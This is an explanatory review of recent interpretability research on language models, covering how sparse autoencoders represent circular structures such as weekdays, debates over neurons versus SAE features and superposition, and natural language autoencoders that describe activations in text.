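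They used SAEs to search for such structures in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped features with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shape of the result. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century each formed a circle in calendar order. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for irreducibility.

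To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation at the weekday's token to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, about as many as by guessing, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

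They found few other interpretable structures, and could not tell whether such structures are rare or their method missed them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, add examples from Llama-3.1-8B, including colors, temperatures and ages. A manifold here is a curved line or surface on which the activations for one concept lie. They chose concepts that vary continuously and wrote prompts in which little else varied. Their examples show that curved structures exist, but not how much of an ordinary activation these structures account for.

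### How an SAE divides a circle

Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0). An SAE could cover the plane with four features pointing right, up, left and down. It would then represent Monday with one feature and every other day with two. Or it could learn seven features, each pointing at one day.

| Dictionary | Features | Average number active | Average L1 penalty |
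|---|---|---|---|
| Four axes | 4 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| One per day | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all of the days exactly, so a sparsity penalty favors the one with a feature for each day. Engels and colleagues argue more generally that an SAE is likely to learn many directions in a plane rather than two, because covering the plane with two requires both to be active at once.

If activations fill the whole circle, an SAE has no natural number of features for representing it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points all around a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features, each feature fired on its own arc, and adding features kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens. An SAE might therefore use its features on ever finer arcs of a frequently occurring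 circle and have none left for rare concepts. In a simulation with one such structure and many simple on-or-off concepts, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they also varied the points' distance from the center, the SAEs stopped dividing the structure into small pieces, and additional features soon brought no benefit. If real activations also vary in their distance from the center, the problem may be small.

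Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs trained on real activations usually end up between the two dictionaries in the table. Some features fire across most of a manifold, others respond only to a small region, and many overlap. They argue that this explains several known weaknesses of SAEs:

- **Unstable dictionaries.** One SAE might place features at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and another at 30, 90 and 150. Both cover the same arc, but few features match. This fits the earlier finding that unstable features span nearly the same region of the activation space in every SAE.
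- **Unreliable steering.** Adding Tuesday's direction at strength 1 to Monday's activation gives a vector halfway between the two days and 1.8 times as far from the center as either.
- **Misleading labels.** A feature's top passages show one part of a manifold, and a reader who sees only those cannot tell that the feature belongs to a larger structure.

One proposal is to look for groups of features that tend to fire together or to exclude each other. Grouping features by how similar their decoder directions are can miss some of these groups, because features for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

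### Averaging around the circle

Suppose a text names Monday and Wednesday once each, and we average the activations at those two tokens. In the plane of the circle, the average is (0.39, 0.49), which points in exactly the same direction as Tuesday and has length 0.62. If the text names each of the seven days once, the average is the center of the circle, and it no longer shows that every activation was at distance 1 from there.

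Averaging may preserve some shared information outside the plane. In the groups that Engels and colleagues found, the direction of greatest variation was usually an overall intensity, which made the structure more like a cone than a flat circle. If all weekdays have a positive intensity, their average does too, so it shows that the text is about days of the week but not which days.

Encoding each token before averaging avoids the cancellation, because feature strengths are never negative. With one feature per day, the mean code for the first text is 0.5 for Monday and 0.5 for Wednesday. If we average the activations first and keep only the largest reading, the code is 0.62 for Tuesday, which isn't in the text.

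The mean code can still understate a topic that is split across several features. For the text that names all seven days, each day's feature has a mean of only 1/7, so the topic could rank below a less prominent one that has a single feature. The remedy for ordinary feature splitting was to add up the group's decoder directions, each multiplied by its mean strength, but here the directions cancel and the sum is zero. Adding up the mean strengths alone gives 1, which correctly shows that every token in the average was a weekday.

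### Seven separate points or a continuous ring

An average halfway between the representations of Monday and Tuesday describes a possible state of the model only if the model uses the space between days. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this in Mistral 7B, where the representation of "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday than that of "very early on Monday" did.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this further, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day of the week and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. At layer 2, they moved the activation at a weekday's token along this curve, then measured the activation at the end of the sentence at layer 28. It changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Earlier work suggests that activations from ordinary text tend to lie where small changes have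 little effect, so this pattern suggests seven separate states. When they moved the activation at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly, which may be why earlier experiments that intervened close to the output found a continuous ring.

They then looked for anything that might occupy the space between days:

- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighboring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large changes in a direction outside the circle moved it by one to two hours.
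- **Uncertainty.** In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near the direction of one of the two days. As the odds became more even, they moved toward the center. At even odds, they were 21–27% closer to it than when the sentence was certain.
- **Ordinary text.** In tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues replaced each final weekday with the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, leaving seven clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together.

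These results make averages around the circle harder to interpret. Some of the uncertain sentences produced two clusters of activations, one near each day, with a mean that lay between them. Gupta and colleagues analyzed such clusters separately to avoid mistaking this mean for a real intermediate state. Averaging different days also moves the result toward the center, so the average over a text that names two days with certainty can resemble the activation for an uncertain sentence.

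If no activations fall between the days on the circle, an SAE with one feature per weekday loses less information than the circular shape suggests. Its seven features can represent the seven states, and their strengths can represent certainty. But the list of features omits the order of the days, which matters for calendar arithmetic.

Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are a discrete concept, so colors or temperatures may behave differently. The model's scores for the names of the days also account for much, but not all, of the seven-part pattern. Researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies the activations that occur in ordinary text.

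### What a neuron contributes

While this work proposes units larger than a single SAE feature, other researchers argue that the model already has usable units. An MLP block's output at token t is

$$\text{mlp}_t = \sum_j a_{t,j}\,w_j,$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is the activation of neuron j and $w_j$ is a fixed vector. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but it is exact, and nobody has to train it. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate. The product can be negative, so a neuron can add its vector or subtract it. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's poles.

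Most earlier work judged neurons by the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, also examined what each neuron adds to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", though its inputs alone make it seem to have two unrelated functions. An automated description of the neuron, based on when it activates, does not mention John.

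A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, since a neuron might contribute one concept when it adds its vector and an unrelated one when it subtracts the vector.

They addressed two other objections to neurons as units. One is that a vector might mean different things in different layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. The other is that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

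Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate a neuron's vector into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens averages the effects of small changes in an activation over many token positions. According to Anthropic, some positions add so much noise that they corrupt the average, and a newer version of the lens mostly discards them. Some of the neuron readings are therefore probably wrong, and the lens could easily miss a concept that has no clear effect on words.

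*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. SAE features, similarly, usually do less well than trained probes. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

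### How many neurons a model needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for neurons. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which divides each MLP block into many small blocks, called experts, and routes each token to only a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at every token, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, that increase would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6%.

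They then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that mattered far more than the rest. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A language model given the description predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with random text for comparison.
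- When predicted activations replaced the real ones, they undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.
- Texts written to match the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a given neuron. The test doesn't show that the description can separate those passages from similar ones that don't activate the neuron. The 73% figure applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues say that the descriptions become less precise as activations weaken, and that some neurons are polysemantic. They also point out that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as one concept.

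*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, repeated the first experiment on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
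| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer at each token. Gemma Scope 2's SAEs for the same model use between 10 and 150 features at a layer. The neuron figure concerns the MLP outputs of all layers together, while the SAE figure concerns a reconstruction at one layer. Still, a person could read the SAE's list of features for one token, but not the list of neurons.

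In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions the original figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the required share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. But inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

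### The dispute over superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which he and other researchers first described the phenomenon.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. The neurons did not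 become less coherent, which they should have if small networks had to pack unrelated concepts together.

Cammarata also reexamined the best-known example of superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread its output over several dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored information about the car in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata found no later neurons that did, and he knows of no second published example with the right structure.

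For the remaining neurons with several apparent meanings, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing gradually comes to detect related things also. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated inputs.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous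 measure. The tools, models and criteria have all changed since then, so comparing the figures does not show how much the neurons themselves have improved.

However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image model, principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata's account could still hold, because AlexNet predates the improvements he credits for clean neurons. Neurons that are easy to interpret on common text may also be harder to interpret in unfamiliar situations, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that a main purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate unexpected behavior in such situations.

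Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream could still be in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the resulting errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. She also cites a method for decomposing a model's weights that found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

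The number of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B supports her distinction. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so by layer 16, about 229,000 neurons could have added their vectors to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. These vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, and clear neurons do not rule it out, because the stream would contain many overlapping directions even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

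### What neurons leave out of an activation

Researchers who use SAEs can also reply that neurons and SAE features describe different things. Neurons account only for what the MLP blocks add to the residual stream, while an SAE trained on the stream describes the total, including what attention has brought in from earlier tokens. For example, attention can move information from "river" to "bank" without any neuron at "bank" contributing it. A neuron at "river" may have produced that information, but finding that neuron requires tracing the path between the two tokens.

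A readable list of neurons does not by itself explain what the model does. Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually depend on many neurons, so a reader still has to work out how these combine. Tigges and colleagues found that removing weak activations had a modest effect on average, but an average over ordinary text could hide a large effect on a rare task.

Neuron activations can be averaged over a prompt just as feature strengths can. The average of an MLP block's output is the sum of the vectors $w_j$, each multiplied by its neuron's mean activation, with no reconstruction error. However, a neuron with an activation of 3 at one token and −3 at another has a mean of zero over the two, although it affected both. The contributions cancel, as they do for points on opposite sides of a circle. Averaging the positive and negative parts separately over both tokens gives 1.5 and −1.5, which keeps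 both contributions visible but doubles an already long list of means.

### Descriptions without a dictionary

Some researchers no longer aim for a complete list of units. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable components, but over the past year it has shifted toward research that can soon help with safety and toward describing models at different levels of abstraction.

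One of the team's newer tools does without a dictionary altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models to pass an activation through ordinary text. The first model, the verbalizer, receives an activation x and writes a few paragraphs s about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average of

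$$\lVert x - \text{reconstructor}(s) \rVert^2.$$

Both models start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activation comes from. They are first trained on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which is enough to explain about 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to better reconstructions, which raises the share to 60–80%. The reward does not require the text to be readable or true, but starting from summaries and penalizing too much drift in style keeps it readable.

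A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in free text, whereas an SAE is limited to a fixed set of features. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and ended the second line with "rabbit". The autoencoder's description of the model's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

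Because the verbalizer can write anything, it can also invent details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, it might name a king the passage never mentions. Invented details usually fit the passage's theme, and a claim is more likely to be true when it recurs at neighboring tokens.

The main drawback of these descriptions for whole prompts is that they have no coordinates. A prompt of 200 tokens yields 200 short texts that don't share a fixed set of entries, so a researcher can't average them, subtract one from another, or test their differences for significance. The verbalizer also samples its words at random, so the same activation can produce different descriptions on different runs.

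Researchers can recover some numbers by counting mentions in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied cases where early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages. They searched the descriptions for names of languages and found references to the language of the reply well before the model switched to it. The share of tokens whose descriptions mention Russian is analogous to a feature's firing rate, and researchers can compare it between prompts. But they have to decide what to count, whereas an SAE provides tens of thousands of candidates without requiring them to guess first.

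One can also average the reconstructed activations, but the result is again a vector without labels. If given an average activation, the verbalizer would produce one text for the whole prompt. It learned only from single activations, so it could have the same trouble with averages as SAEs trained on single tokens. An invented detail would also be harder to spot without neighboring descriptions to compare.
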